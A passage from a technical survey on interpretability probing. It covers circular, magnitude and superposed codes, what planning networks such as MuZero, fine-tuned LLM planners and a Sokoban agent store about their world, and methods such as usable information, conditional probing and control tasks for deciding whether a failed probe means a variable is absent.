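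(cos θ, sin θ), where θ = 2π*k*/7.

A linear classifier with seven outputs can read this encoding perfectly. For each day *j* it computes cos θ cos θⱼ + sin θ sin θⱼ, which equals cos(θ − θⱼ) and is largest for the right day. A linear probe that has to output the number *k* is inaccurate, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but six apart as numbers. The best linear fit explains 66% of the variance and returns 2 for Monday and 4 for Sunday, where the correct answers are 0 and 6.

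The remedy is to train one linear probe for the cosine and another for the sine, then calculate the angle from the two. The typical sign of a circular code is a linear fit that is moderately good overall but makes large errors where the cycle restarts. A real activation also has many other dimensions that may distinguish the days, so a linear probe might succeed on the whole activation even if it would fail on the circle alone.

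The same problem can affect ordinary numbers if a network handles them digit by digit. Suppose it stores each digit of a two-digit number on its own circle of ten positions. A linear probe for the whole number would explain about 63% of the variance and typically be off by 17, although the activation determines the number exactly. Reading each digit from the angle on its circle and then combining the digits would recover the number. Real models may mix linear and circular codes. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists spiral representations of the numbers used in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. If a spiral winds around an axis, a linear probe can estimate a number's size from the position along the axis and still miss the information in the angle around it.

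A decoder that returns an angle can also find values that the network doesn't use. The 2024 paper reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously, with the time of day shifting a day towards its neighbours. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences that combined each weekday with 22 clock times. The clock time shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

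Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The network's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if it were switching among seven states. They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the predicted hour, but moving it in a direction outside the circle that separated early times from late ones changed it by one to two hours. Since the activation held the time of day outside the circle, a decoder that reported a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday as midnight would be wrong. Choosing the nearest of the seven days would be safer.

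### Codes by magnitude in recurrent networks

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found an encoding that stores several items in the same directions at different scales. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them in order. The hidden state therefore had to contain the entire sequence by the end of the input.

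A simplified version with three items, each +1 or −1, shows how such a code works. The network stores them in a single number:

*h* = 4*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃.

The sign of *h* always gives *x*₁. It matches *x*₂ and *x*₃ only half the time, so a linear probe with its threshold at zero does no better than guessing on those two. A decoder that removes one item at a time can recover all three. For example, if *h* = 3, then *x*₁ is +1. Subtracting 4 leaves −1, so *x*₂ is −1. Adding 2 leaves +1, which is *x*₃. Csordás and colleagues compare the layers of such a code to those of an onion.

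A GRU has gates that control how much of each new token enters its hidden state. In the smallest GRUs, these gates closed gradually over the sequence, giving each token its own scale. In the largest, the gates for different entries of the hidden state closed sharply at different times, so different tokens ended up in different entries.

To test whether the networks relied on these codes, the researchers tried to replace selected tokens in the stored sequence and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. A linear intervention rotated the hidden state and replaced the set of dimensions assigned to each position. The magnitude-based intervention replaced token A with token B at position *j* by computing

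*h*(new) = *h* + γⱼ(*e*_B − *e*_A),

where *e*_A and *e*_B are learned vectors for the tokens and γⱼ is a learned scale for the position. The table shows the share of sequences that came out right.

| Entries in hidden state | Original repeat task | Linear intervention | Magnitude-based intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
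| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The networks with 128 and 256 entries are a middle case. Interventions on linear subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens succeeded 54% and 97% of the time in these networks, but only 1% of the time in the two smallest. To check whether the linear method was simply too weak for small networks, Csordás and colleagues also tried it on small control networks that did not feed their own outputs back in while repeating, and it worked.

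These figures measure the effects of interventions, so they don't directly measure how accurate a linear probe would be. A probe might well read the token with the largest scale, as it can read *x*₁ in the simplified example. A sign of this encoding is a linear readout that works for some positions but gets worse as their scale shrinks, together with a scaled intervention that works at every position. The smaller networks seem to use magnitude because they have limited space, since the larger networks kept the tokens in separate subspaces.

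### Superposition

In the simplified magnitude code, the hidden state is a weighted sum of the items. The network writes them linearly, and only reading them back requires something nonlinear. The same can happen whenever a network represents more concepts than its activation has dimensions, an arrangement known as *superposition*. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, write this as

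*y* = *Wz*,

where *z* lists the strength of every concept, *y* is the activation, and each column of *W* is the direction for one concept. If there are more concepts than dimensions, many different lists *z* produce the same activation. The reader can still find the right one if few concepts are active at a time, by looking for a list that explains the activation with as few active concepts as possible.

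Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show where a linear probe goes wrong. Give them directions 120 degrees apart,

*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−½, √3/2), *w*₃ = (−½, −√3/2),

and let exactly two be active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. The probe has to say whether the strength of concept 1 exceeds 0.5. Its training data contains concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3.

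A probe that computes *y*₁ + *y*₂/√3 solves the training task perfectly. When concepts 1 and 2 are active, the sum equals *z*₁. When concepts 2 and 3 are active, it equals −*z*₃, which is never above 0.5. But when concepts 1 and 3 are active, it equals *z*₁ − *z*₃. If *z*₁ is 0.9 and *z*₃ is 0.8, the probe returns 0.1 and misses concept 1. If every strength between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probe's accuracy falls from 100% on the training pairs to 62.5% on the new pair.

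A sparse decoder would first determine that the activation lies between the directions for concepts 1 and 3. Only one combination of those two directions produces the activation, so the decoder recovers the values 0.9 and 0.8 exactly. This decoding is nonlinear because the formula depends on which concepts are active.

With many concepts, *sparse coding* does the same by solving a small optimisation problem for each activation, choosing *z* to minimise

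½‖*y* − *Wz*‖² + λ Σ|*z*ᵢ|.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many concepts. When *W* is unknown, the method must also learn it from examples, as a *dictionary* of directions.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million concepts with 100 active at once. They estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts and a linear method about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. Both estimates are calculated by setting the unknown constants in two scaling formulas to one, so they are not exact thresholds. In their simulations, the nonlinear method needed about twice as many dimensions as the basic formula gives, which would raise its requirement here to about 1,840.

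Many individual probes may still work at 4,096 dimensions despite these estimates. By the earlier estimate for random directions, 100 other active concepts of equal strength would add interference of only about √(100/4,096), or 0.16 times the strength of the target. That is often small enough for a probe to detect whether a concept is present. Recovering every concept's strength, including in unfavourable combinations, is much harder.

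Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the methods on artificial activations, withholding some combinations of concepts from training. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with a learned dictionary was 0.92 accurate on the new combinations, and a linear probe was 0.83 accurate. With thousands of concepts, sparse coding fell behind the linear probe because the learned directions were mostly wrong. When given the true dictionary, sparse coding reached about 0.97 for every number of concepts tested, up to 10,000.

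*Sparse autoencoders*, a popular tool for finding concepts in language models, did no better than a linear probe. They also learn a dictionary, but they use a fixed encoder to decide which concepts are active instead of solving a new problem for each activation. The reason for their poor result is less certain. In the abstract published in the proceedings of the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the fixed encoder and say that replacing it helps even with the autoencoder's own dictionary. In their updated preprint, the source of the figures given here, they report that replacing the encoder made no meaningful difference and blame the dictionary.

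Superposition can be harder to notice than the other codes. A linear probe may do so well on ordinary test data that a nonlinear probe can barely improve on it. A nonlinear probe trained on the same combinations of concepts may also fail on new ones, because its training doesn't constrain its output for them. The clearest sign of superposition is a drop in accuracy when familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

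Tests of these methods on real language models have not yet shown such a drop. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, a linear probe averaged 95.62%, sparse coding 95.79% and a sparse autoencoder 94.63%, but the test data contained no deliberately withheld combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that withholds them. The argument that superposition makes linear probes fail is so far based on theory and artificial data, and a probe's high score on ordinary text does not confirm or refute it.

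## What a planning network stores instead of the full world state

Every code in the previous section stores the variable in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A network that plans may instead drop the variable, because choosing a good action rarely requires the full world state. In that case, a state decoder fails to find the variable because it isn't there, and a more powerful decoder would fail too.

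### What a planner can forget

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from rewards, has a theory of what information an agent can discard without acting any worse. A *state abstraction* φ gives each world state *s* a label φ(*s*), and the agent treats states with the same label as the same state. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) uses three kinds of abstraction, each of which can merge more states than the one before. In the paper's notation, *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′.

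An abstraction preserves the *dynamics* if it merges two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ only when, for every action *a* and every label *x*,

*R*(*s*₁, *a*) = *R*(*s*₂, *a*) and
Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*₁, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*₂, *a*),

where both sums run over the states *s*′ with label *x*. The agent can then still predict the reward and the label that follow from any action, and so simulate the future as far ahead as it likes.

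Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. An abstraction preserves the *optimal values* if it merges two states only when *Q*\*(*s*₁, *a*) = *Q*\*(*s*₂, *a*) for every action *a*. It preserves the *optimal action* if it merges two states only when the best action is the same in both.

A small example shows what each one drops. Four boxes stand in a row, numbered from the left, and each has a name painted on it. A robot at box 2 has to carry a key from box 1 to box 3. Box 4 contains a coin, which can end up anywhere. The robot can step left or right, grab an object or put one down, and each action carries a penalty of 1. Trying something impossible, such as grabbing an object from another box, carries a penalty of 2 and changes nothing. The best plan is to step left, grab the key, step right twice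 and put the key down, for a total penalty of 5.

The table shows whether each kind of abstraction can represent a situation the same way after a single fact changes.

| Change | Preserves dynamics | Preserves values | Preserves best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes 3 and 4 swap names | Same | Same | Same |
| The coin is in box 3 | Different | Same | Same |
| The robot is at box 3 | Different | Different | Same |
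| The key is in box 4 | Different | Different | Different |

Moving the coin to box 3 changes the dynamics, because after one step to the right the robot could grab it for a cost of 1 instead of 2. But it doesn't change the values at box 2. The total cost is still 5 if the robot starts by stepping left, and 7 if it starts by stepping right or reaching for a coin that isn't there. Only a coin in box 2 would change these values, because starting by grabbing it would bring the total to 6. To preserve the values, the robot therefore needs to store only whether the coin is within reach. Moving the robot to box 3 raises the cost of the best plan to 6, but the best first step is still to the left.

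If a network stored only these values, a probe could tell whether the coin is within reach but not which box it is in. The theory gives only the minimum a network must store. A network may store more because training left it with facts it doesn't need, or because it needs facts to work out its answer that the answer itself doesn't contain. Storing the best action also doesn't show that a network planned, since one that stores only "left" may have worked out the whole route or memorised what to do in such situations.

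### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, is a good place to test these ideas because nobody doubts that it plans. AlphaZero's search program needs the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules, which consists of three networks:

*s*₀ = *h*(*o*)
*r*ₖ, *s*ₖ = *g*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ)
*p*ₖ, *v*ₖ = *f*(*s*ₖ).

MuZero's first network turns an observation *o*, such as a board, into a hidden state. The second, *g*, takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. Applying *g* repeatedly, called *unrolling* the model, simulates a sequence of actions, and MuZero's search compares many such sequences. For each hidden state, a researcher can replay the same actions in the real game to find the position that the hidden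 state should represent. The earlier test on a chess network had no such ground truth.

Training adjusts the three networks so that the predicted rewards, policies and values match those from actual play and search. As Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out, nothing in this training requires MuZero to predict future observations or hidden states. MuZero needs only a *value equivalent* model, one that agrees with the real game on

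*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ · (average value of the next state),

where γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Its hidden states may otherwise look nothing like the game's. In the example with the boxes, a model that only has to evaluate plans that leave the coin alone can omit the coin and still be value equivalent.

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) studied what MuZero learns in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The true state is just the car's position and velocity. They gave MuZero a hidden state of four numbers and plotted it in three dimensions. MuZero had recovered much of the true state without being trained to, but had stretched some regions and compressed others. States were close together if the car could move quickly between them, and states with very different values were far apart even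 if their positions and velocities were similar.

This is to be expected, since both position and velocity affect how soon the car reaches the top, which leaves little for the network to discard. The researchers also took one successful run and computed the hidden state at each moment in two ways, by encoding the actual observation with *h* and by unrolling *g* from the start of the run. The two paths should have coincided, but they occupied completely different regions of the space, and this happened repeatedly in other runs. This second finding matters more for decoders, because a decoder trained on encoded states would face unfamiliar inputs as soon as MuZero began predicting future states with *g*.

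The imagined states were still good enough to act on. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" their agents by letting them see the real state only once every so many steps. All the agents, including ordinary MuZero, kept solving the task when they saw the real state every ten steps, although the test used only one training run for each kind of agent. The imagined states evidently contained what the agents needed, but in a different format from the encoded states.

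### Decoding MuZero's imagined positions

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained decoders for two board games and three Atari video games. They trained each decoder together with MuZero, by minimising

*L* = *L*(MuZero) + λ*L*(decoder) + μ*L*(consistency).

The decoder loss compares each decoded board or screen with the true one, for both encoded and unrolled states. The consistency loss, used only for the Atari games, pulls the two kinds of state together. The weights λ and μ scale the two losses. Both losses also changed MuZero's own networks, so training pushed the hidden states to be readable. The results therefore don't show what a decoder added after training would read in an ordinary MuZero.

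During training, MuZero unrolled five steps at a time. The researchers then decoded states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps.

| Game | Decoded from the real observation | As unrolling gets deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9) | Stones accurate | Reliable for a few steps, blurry by 20 |
| Gomoku (15×15) | Mostly accurate, with some faint false stones | Reliable for a few steps, blurry by 20 |
| Breakout | Outlines match, but no ball | Score, paddle and bricks can blur |
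| Ms. Pacman | Moving objects unclear | Score, Pacman and ghosts can blur |
| Pong | Ball faintly visible | Score and ball can blur |

In the board games, the decoded positions stayed fairly close to the actual ones even when MuZero unrolled its model from the first move to the last. In the Atari games, they stayed close for the five steps used in training and then diverged.

The Breakout network probably did represent the ball, even though the decoder left it out of the image. In Breakout, the player hits a ball with a paddle, so the ball's position affects the value of almost every action, and the network played well. The ball covers only a few of the decoded image's 9,216 pixels, so a decoder can omit it and still get nearly the whole picture right.

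Guei and colleagues also varied the weight of the decoder loss in Breakout. At weights of 1 and 15 the decoded screens were mostly wrong, and at 25 and 35 they were much better. The game scores showed no such trend: with the consistency loss on, the network scored 384 at a weight of 1 and 359 at a weight of 35, compared with 383 for a network trained without a decoder. Whether the decoder could read the screen thus depended on the weight of its loss during training, and had little to do with how well MuZero played. Hamrick and colleagues similarly found that training MuZero to predict observations made its model slightly more accurate without changing its behaviour in any important way.

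In Gomoku, where five in a row wins, MuZero's search sometimes continues past the end of the game. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the win. MuZero's internal state still encoded who had won even where the decoder could no longer recover the stones, which fits the idea that it preserves information about value ahead of other details. However, MuZero was trained far less on such positions, and that alone could explain the blur.

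### Language models that move objects between containers

Li, Cao and Cheung designed a task, called REPLACE, in which the three kinds of abstraction require different facts. A language model reads a description of a row of containers, the objects in each, the agent's position and the desired arrangement, then has to write a sequence of actions that produces that arrangement. Llama 2 13B reached the goal in 3% of cases without fine-tuning and in 88% after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples.

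The researchers trained small nonlinear probes on the activation from which the model predicts its next action. They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. To make different facts comparable, they converted the F1 score *x* into a *recovery rate*,

max(*x* − β, 0) / (1 − β),

where β is the score from guessing at random in proportion to how common each answer is. A rate of 0% means no better than guessing, and 100% means perfect. The table gives the results for Llama 2 13B.

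| Fact | What it helps to preserve | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of each container | Nothing | 21% | 18% |
| Objects in each container | Dynamics | 4% | 8% |
| Agent's position | Dynamics and values | 17% | 98% |
| Objects the agent holds | Dynamics and values | 32% | 29% |
| Objects within reach | Values | 44% | 91% |
| Containers to visit, in order | Values | 0% | 59% |
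| Next object to move | Values and best action | 12% | 80% |
| Direction of the next object | Best action | 18% | 92% |

Fine-tuning made most facts that matter for reaching the goal much easier to recover and hardly changed how well the others could be recovered. A researcher who probed only for the containers' contents would have concluded that the model represented almost nothing about its world. Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that the model keeps a representation suited to the goal and discards the rest.

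They tested this by changing which facts mattered. In the original task, the objects' colours are irrelevant. In a new version, the agent also has to paint objects, so it needs to know whether a nearby object has the wrong colour. The recovery rate for that fact was 0% in a model fine-tuned on the original task and 38% in one fine-tuned on the new task. The colour itself remained almost unreadable in both models.

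The objects the agent is holding are an exception to this pattern. They determine what it can put down, so the values depend on them, yet their recovery rate was about 30% with or without fine-tuning. The paper does not discuss this exception and lists held objects among the facts that the probes successfully recovered.

The model also keeps information about the contents of the containers, but at earlier positions in the text. The probes in the table read only the activation at the end of the text, where this information was missing. When the researchers instead gave a probe the activations at the words that name an object, it recovered the object's container 96% of the time. *Attention*, a mechanism that copies information from one position to another, lets a language model use information from earlier tokens, so the model doesn't need to carry every object's location forward to the last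 token.

This raises a doubt about the 91% for objects within reach. The main probes for that fact, unlike those for the other facts, received the activations at the object's name as well as the final activation. The activations at the name encode the object's container, and the final activation encodes the agent's position. An object is within reach if the two match, so a nonlinear probe could have made the comparison itself. Li, Cao and Cheung infer that the model had already combined the two, because a probe given only the object's activations did much worse (42% instead of 92% in that test). But a probe that combined the two itself would also do worse without the agent's position.

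The probe for the direction of the next object avoids this problem because it used only the final activation. But the model was about to write an action that depends on that direction, so the activation is expected to contain it. The list of containers to visit is better evidence that the model looks further ahead, although its average of 59% includes the next container.

### A planner that knows which actions are valid

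Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, used linear probes on a different model, Gemma 2 9B, which they fine-tuned on two standard planning problems. In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time, and in a simplified version of Logistics, an aeroplane delivers packages. Models trained to write only the actions produced plans that reached the goal in 97 to 100% of new problems of the same size.

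The researchers stopped each plan at a random step, listed every possible next action and tested whether a probe could distinguish the valid ones from the invalid ones. From the middle layers onwards, the probes' F1 scores were close to 1. Probes for individual facts about the state were much less consistent. In Blocksworld, a probe could detect perfectly whether the arm was empty, but did poorly on whether a particular block was on top of another. In Logistics, the hardest fact was which location a package was at.

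A model that can tell valid Blocksworld actions from invalid ones must use the arrangement of the blocks somewhere, because taking block A off block B is valid only if A is on B. This makes it unlikely that the model is abstracting, keeping the arm's status and dropping the arrangement. It may use the arrangement at other tokens, or in a form that a linear probe on the action's own tokens cannot read.

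Emami and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may also come from how F1 works. With five blocks, there are 20 possible facts of the form "A is on B", and at most four can be true at once, whereas the arm is empty about half the time. Suppose a probe correctly identifies 90% of true cases and wrongly marks 10% of false ones as true. Its F1 is 0.90 if half the cases are true, but 0.64 if only one in ten is, because there are then as many false positives as true positives. Low scores for rare facts are therefore weak evidence that the model represents them badly.

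Emami and colleagues also compared models trained on three kinds of data: optimal plans, random sequences of valid actions, and random sequences that never return to an earlier state. Under the abstraction that preserves only the best action, a model trained on optimal plans need not represent which other actions are valid. Its activations still revealed this about as clearly as the other models' activations did, but its output did not. The researchers tested the output by measuring how often a model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one.

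| Training data | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 80% | 82% |
| Random sequences without repeated states | 36% | 33% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% |

A model trained on optimal plans puts nearly all its probability on one action, and the order of the rest doesn't affect the plan it writes. A decoder can apparently read whether the other actions are valid, but the model doesn't seem to use that information to rank them. Emami and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the plans would change, so it's unclear whether the models use it to choose the best action.

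### Plans as arrows on a Sokoban board

The clearest case of a network that stores its plan as something other than future states comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned to play from rewards alone. Nobody gave it a model of the game, and unlike MuZero, it has no separate search program. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for each square of the 8×8 board, and the network updates these numbers three times before every move.

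The researchers guessed that such a network would plan square by square, and probed for two concepts:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, if it ever will
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, if it ever will.

Each concept has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The true values come from playing out the episode and looking back at what happened. A linear probe given only the 32 numbers at a square predicted both concepts far better than a probe given the same square of the network's input, so neither concept was missing by the definition used here. The comparison was uneven because a single input square contains nothing about the rest of the board, while the network could already have gathered information from elsewhere. The result does show that the network brings the relevant information to each square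 in linear form. A probe given the surrounding 3×3 patch did hardly any better, so the network apparently stores each arrow at the square it belongs to.

The arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. As the network computed, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a short route was blocked, the network sometimes replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra updates, the arrows predicted its eventual actions more and more accurately.

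These arrows do not determine a sequence of future boards. If two boxes have separate paths to their targets, the push arrows are the same whichever box the player moves first, but the boards along the way are different. A decoder trained to output "the board ten moves from now" would need the order of the moves, which the arrows alone don't specify, so it might fail even on a network with a complete plan for every box. Representations of future moves in Leela Chess Zero may be another example of a plan stored without the future boards.

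To test whether the network follows the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. A linear probe has one list of weights for each of its five possible outputs. On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added its weights for the direction leading into that route. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the intervention with random probe weights.

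| What the arrows control | Probe weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The network clearly uses the arrows for the player's movement at every layer. For the boxes, the evidence varies by layer. At layer 3, the trained probe succeeded about twenty times as often as the random one. At layer 1, the evidence is much weaker, because the trained probe succeeded in 56% of cases against 32% for the random probes, whose results varied widely (a standard deviation of 14 points). Yet the probes had read the arrows about equally well at all three layers.

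The random probes also succeeded around 30% of the time, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route is sometimes enough to make the network leave it. If so, comparing against random probes is more informative than comparing against no intervention, because it separates the effect of the arrow from the effect of the disturbance.

Bush and colleagues found directions in activation space by training probes on labelled episodes, and each direction could in principle have mixed all 32 numbers at a square. Taufeeque and colleagues later described path channels, each of which is a single number at each square, so a researcher can read much of the plan without combining numbers. The network may tend to use single numbers because its nonlinear functions act on each number separately.

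### Networks that keep the whole board

A network that has to simulate a game can discard much less information than one that only has to plan. In the earlier example, if the network must show the contents of every box after any sequence of actions, it has to keep track of the coin, because the coin will be part of the answer. Othello-GPT is close to a learned simulator of this kind, since it had to predict every legal move, whether good or bad, and linear probes could read who owned each piece.

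Li, Cao and Cheung argue that this success doesn't show that Othello-GPT learned a general model of its world. In their view, the set of legal moves reveals most of the board, so a network that stored only what it needed for its answer would still store nearly the whole board. They therefore recommend probing on tasks where the different abstractions contain different facts.

The recommendation is sound, but the argument about Othello is doubtful. Many boards allow the same moves. For example, when only one square is empty, knowing that the player can move there reveals very little about the other 63 squares. A better explanation may be that the network needs the board as an intermediate result, since the legal moves depend on who owns each piece even though the answer doesn't include ownership.

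More varied experience does not by itself make a network keep more of the state. Li, Cao and Cheung fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on REPLACE solutions that included random legal moves, because exploration might teach it more about how the world works. The model still had to output only actions, and the average recovery rate for the facts that preserve the dynamics fell from 31% to 27%. In Breakout, the decoded screens improved when a larger decoder weight made the screen a more important part of the training target.

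## What a failed probe shows: capacity, baselines and positive controls

A decoder may fail to find a variable because a planning network has dropped it or because the network stores it in a code the decoder can't read. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a definition of absence that an experiment can check and an estimate of how often the decoder would find the variable if it were present.

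### Usable information

Mutual information cannot serve as the definition. By the rule given earlier, known as the *data-processing inequality*, an activation *h* has no more mutual information with a variable *v* than the input *x* does. A layer that preserves its input has exactly as much, whether or not the network ever computes *v*, so no failed probe could show that *v* was absent in this sense.

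*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with an opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it doesn't help an analyst who can't. The paper therefore measures information relative to a family *V* of readers, such as all linear probes.

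Each reader takes an activation and assigns a probability to every possible value of *v*. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so a confident correct answer costs almost nothing and an even guess between two values costs one bit. Write *H*ᵥ(*v* | *h*) for the lowest average loss that readers in the family can achieve, and *H*ᵥ(*v*) for the lowest they can achieve without seeing the activation. The *usable information* is the difference,

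*I*ᵥ(*h* → *v*) = *H*ᵥ(*v*) − *H*ᵥ(*v* | *h*).

If the family contains every possible function, this quantity is the ordinary mutual information. If the family contains only linear predictions of a number, the quantity is proportional to *R*², the share of variance explained.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow from one layer to the next. In the earlier example, two entries are each +1 or −1, and *v* is whether they are equal. The entries determine *v*, so the mutual information is one bit. A linear reader can do no better than predict 50% every time, so the usable information for that reader is zero. If the next layer multiplies the entries, a linear reader can get the full bit from the product.

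### A test of absence

Usable information puts a number on the comparison with the input that defines a missing variable. The obvious method is to subtract what readers obtain from the input from what they obtain from the activation. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a better one, which gives one probe the input alone and another the input and the activation together:

gain = *H*ᵥ(*v* | *x*) − *H*ᵥ(*v* | *x*, *h*).

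Subtracting the input baseline and measuring the conditional gain can give different results. Suppose *v* consists of two independent yes-or-no facts, and a linear probe can read the first only from the input and the second only from the activation. Each source provides one bit, so subtracting gives zero, which wrongly suggests that the layer contributed nothing. The conditional gain is one bit, which is right because the layer made the second fact readable.

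A gain of zero means that the variable *v* is missing relative to the family of readers tested. If a wider family has a positive gain, the variable was present but unreadable to the first family. But if the family is wide enough to include readers that can compute *v* from the input alone, the input already brings the loss to its minimum, and the gain is zero however clearly the network represents *v*.

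Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the room left for improvement *headroom*. He defines a floor, the best *R*² possible from a chosen part of the input, and a ceiling, the best possible from all of it, and converts the probe's *R*² into

share of headroom = (*R*² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

He tried this on transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much their true effects vary, which it is not given. He probed for the total weight and used as a baseline how well the studies' reported sampling variances alone predict it.

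| | Floor | Probe's *R*² | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Shifted data | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 82% |

The raw score fell by more than a third on the shifted data, but those data also contained less information about the total weight. The network's activations still yielded about four-fifths of what was available, so the drop alone doesn't show that the representation broke down. Conditional probing alone would also have been misleading, because with linear readers the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 while the headroom fell almost proportionally, from 0.62 to 0.33.

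### A ladder of readers

Researchers can start with the decoder that failed and then try stronger ones. In the table, a decoder "works" if it does better than the same kind of decoder applied to the input and to an untrained network.

| Carried-over decoder | Refitted linear probe | Refitted nonlinear probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Works | The coordinates changed |
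| Fails | Fails | Works | The code is nonlinear, or the probe computed the answer |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The variable is missing, or no reader on the ladder suits its code |

Each increase in a probe's complexity makes a false positive more likely and requires more data. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of usable information becomes reliable as the number of examples grows, with an error that typically halves when the data quadruples but is larger for a more complex family of probes. A nonlinear probe that fails on a few hundred examples may therefore have failed for lack of data, like the full quadratic probes that overfitted in Lee and Kondor's experiment on grammatical agreement.

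A *learning curve* plots the probe's accuracy on new examples against the number of examples it trained on. If accuracy is still rising at the largest number, the experiment used too little data to support a negative conclusion. A flat curve is more reassuring but not decisive. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites earlier findings that probes stop improving after some amount of data, while adding new *kinds* of data continues to help.

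*Description length* summarizes the whole curve in one number. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible. They train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and each new label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gave it. For 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels, guessing takes 1,000 bits. If the probe guesses for the first 50 labels and then needs 0.1 bits for each of the rest, the total is 50 + 95 = 145 bits, compared with 910 if it guesses for the first 900.

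Two probes can reach the same final accuracy even if one learns the variable much more easily, so comparing only their final accuracy would miss the difference. If the probe that learns more easily reads the activations and the other reads the raw input, the network has made the variable much easier to learn, and the variable isn't missing from the activations.

### Random labels

A strong probe may succeed by memorising. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, credits Hewitt and Liang with the standard safeguard, the *control task*, in which the probe must learn random labels. For example, each word might get a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. The activations can't encode labels that a researcher invented afterwards, so the probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy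 on the control task.

Nadaf used a control task when testing a nonlinear probe on answers the logit lens had missed. To pass, the probe had to rank the right answer in its top ten in at least 10% of cases and have a selectivity of at least 5 percentage points. The control task revealed six false positives.

Shuffling the labels across examples shows what score a probe can reach when there is nothing to learn. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which follows language models through training, probes with shuffled labels stayed below 0.56 on most of the task groups tested but reached 0.585 on one. A score of 0.58 with the real labels would therefore not count as success on that group.

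### What the input and an untrained network already provide

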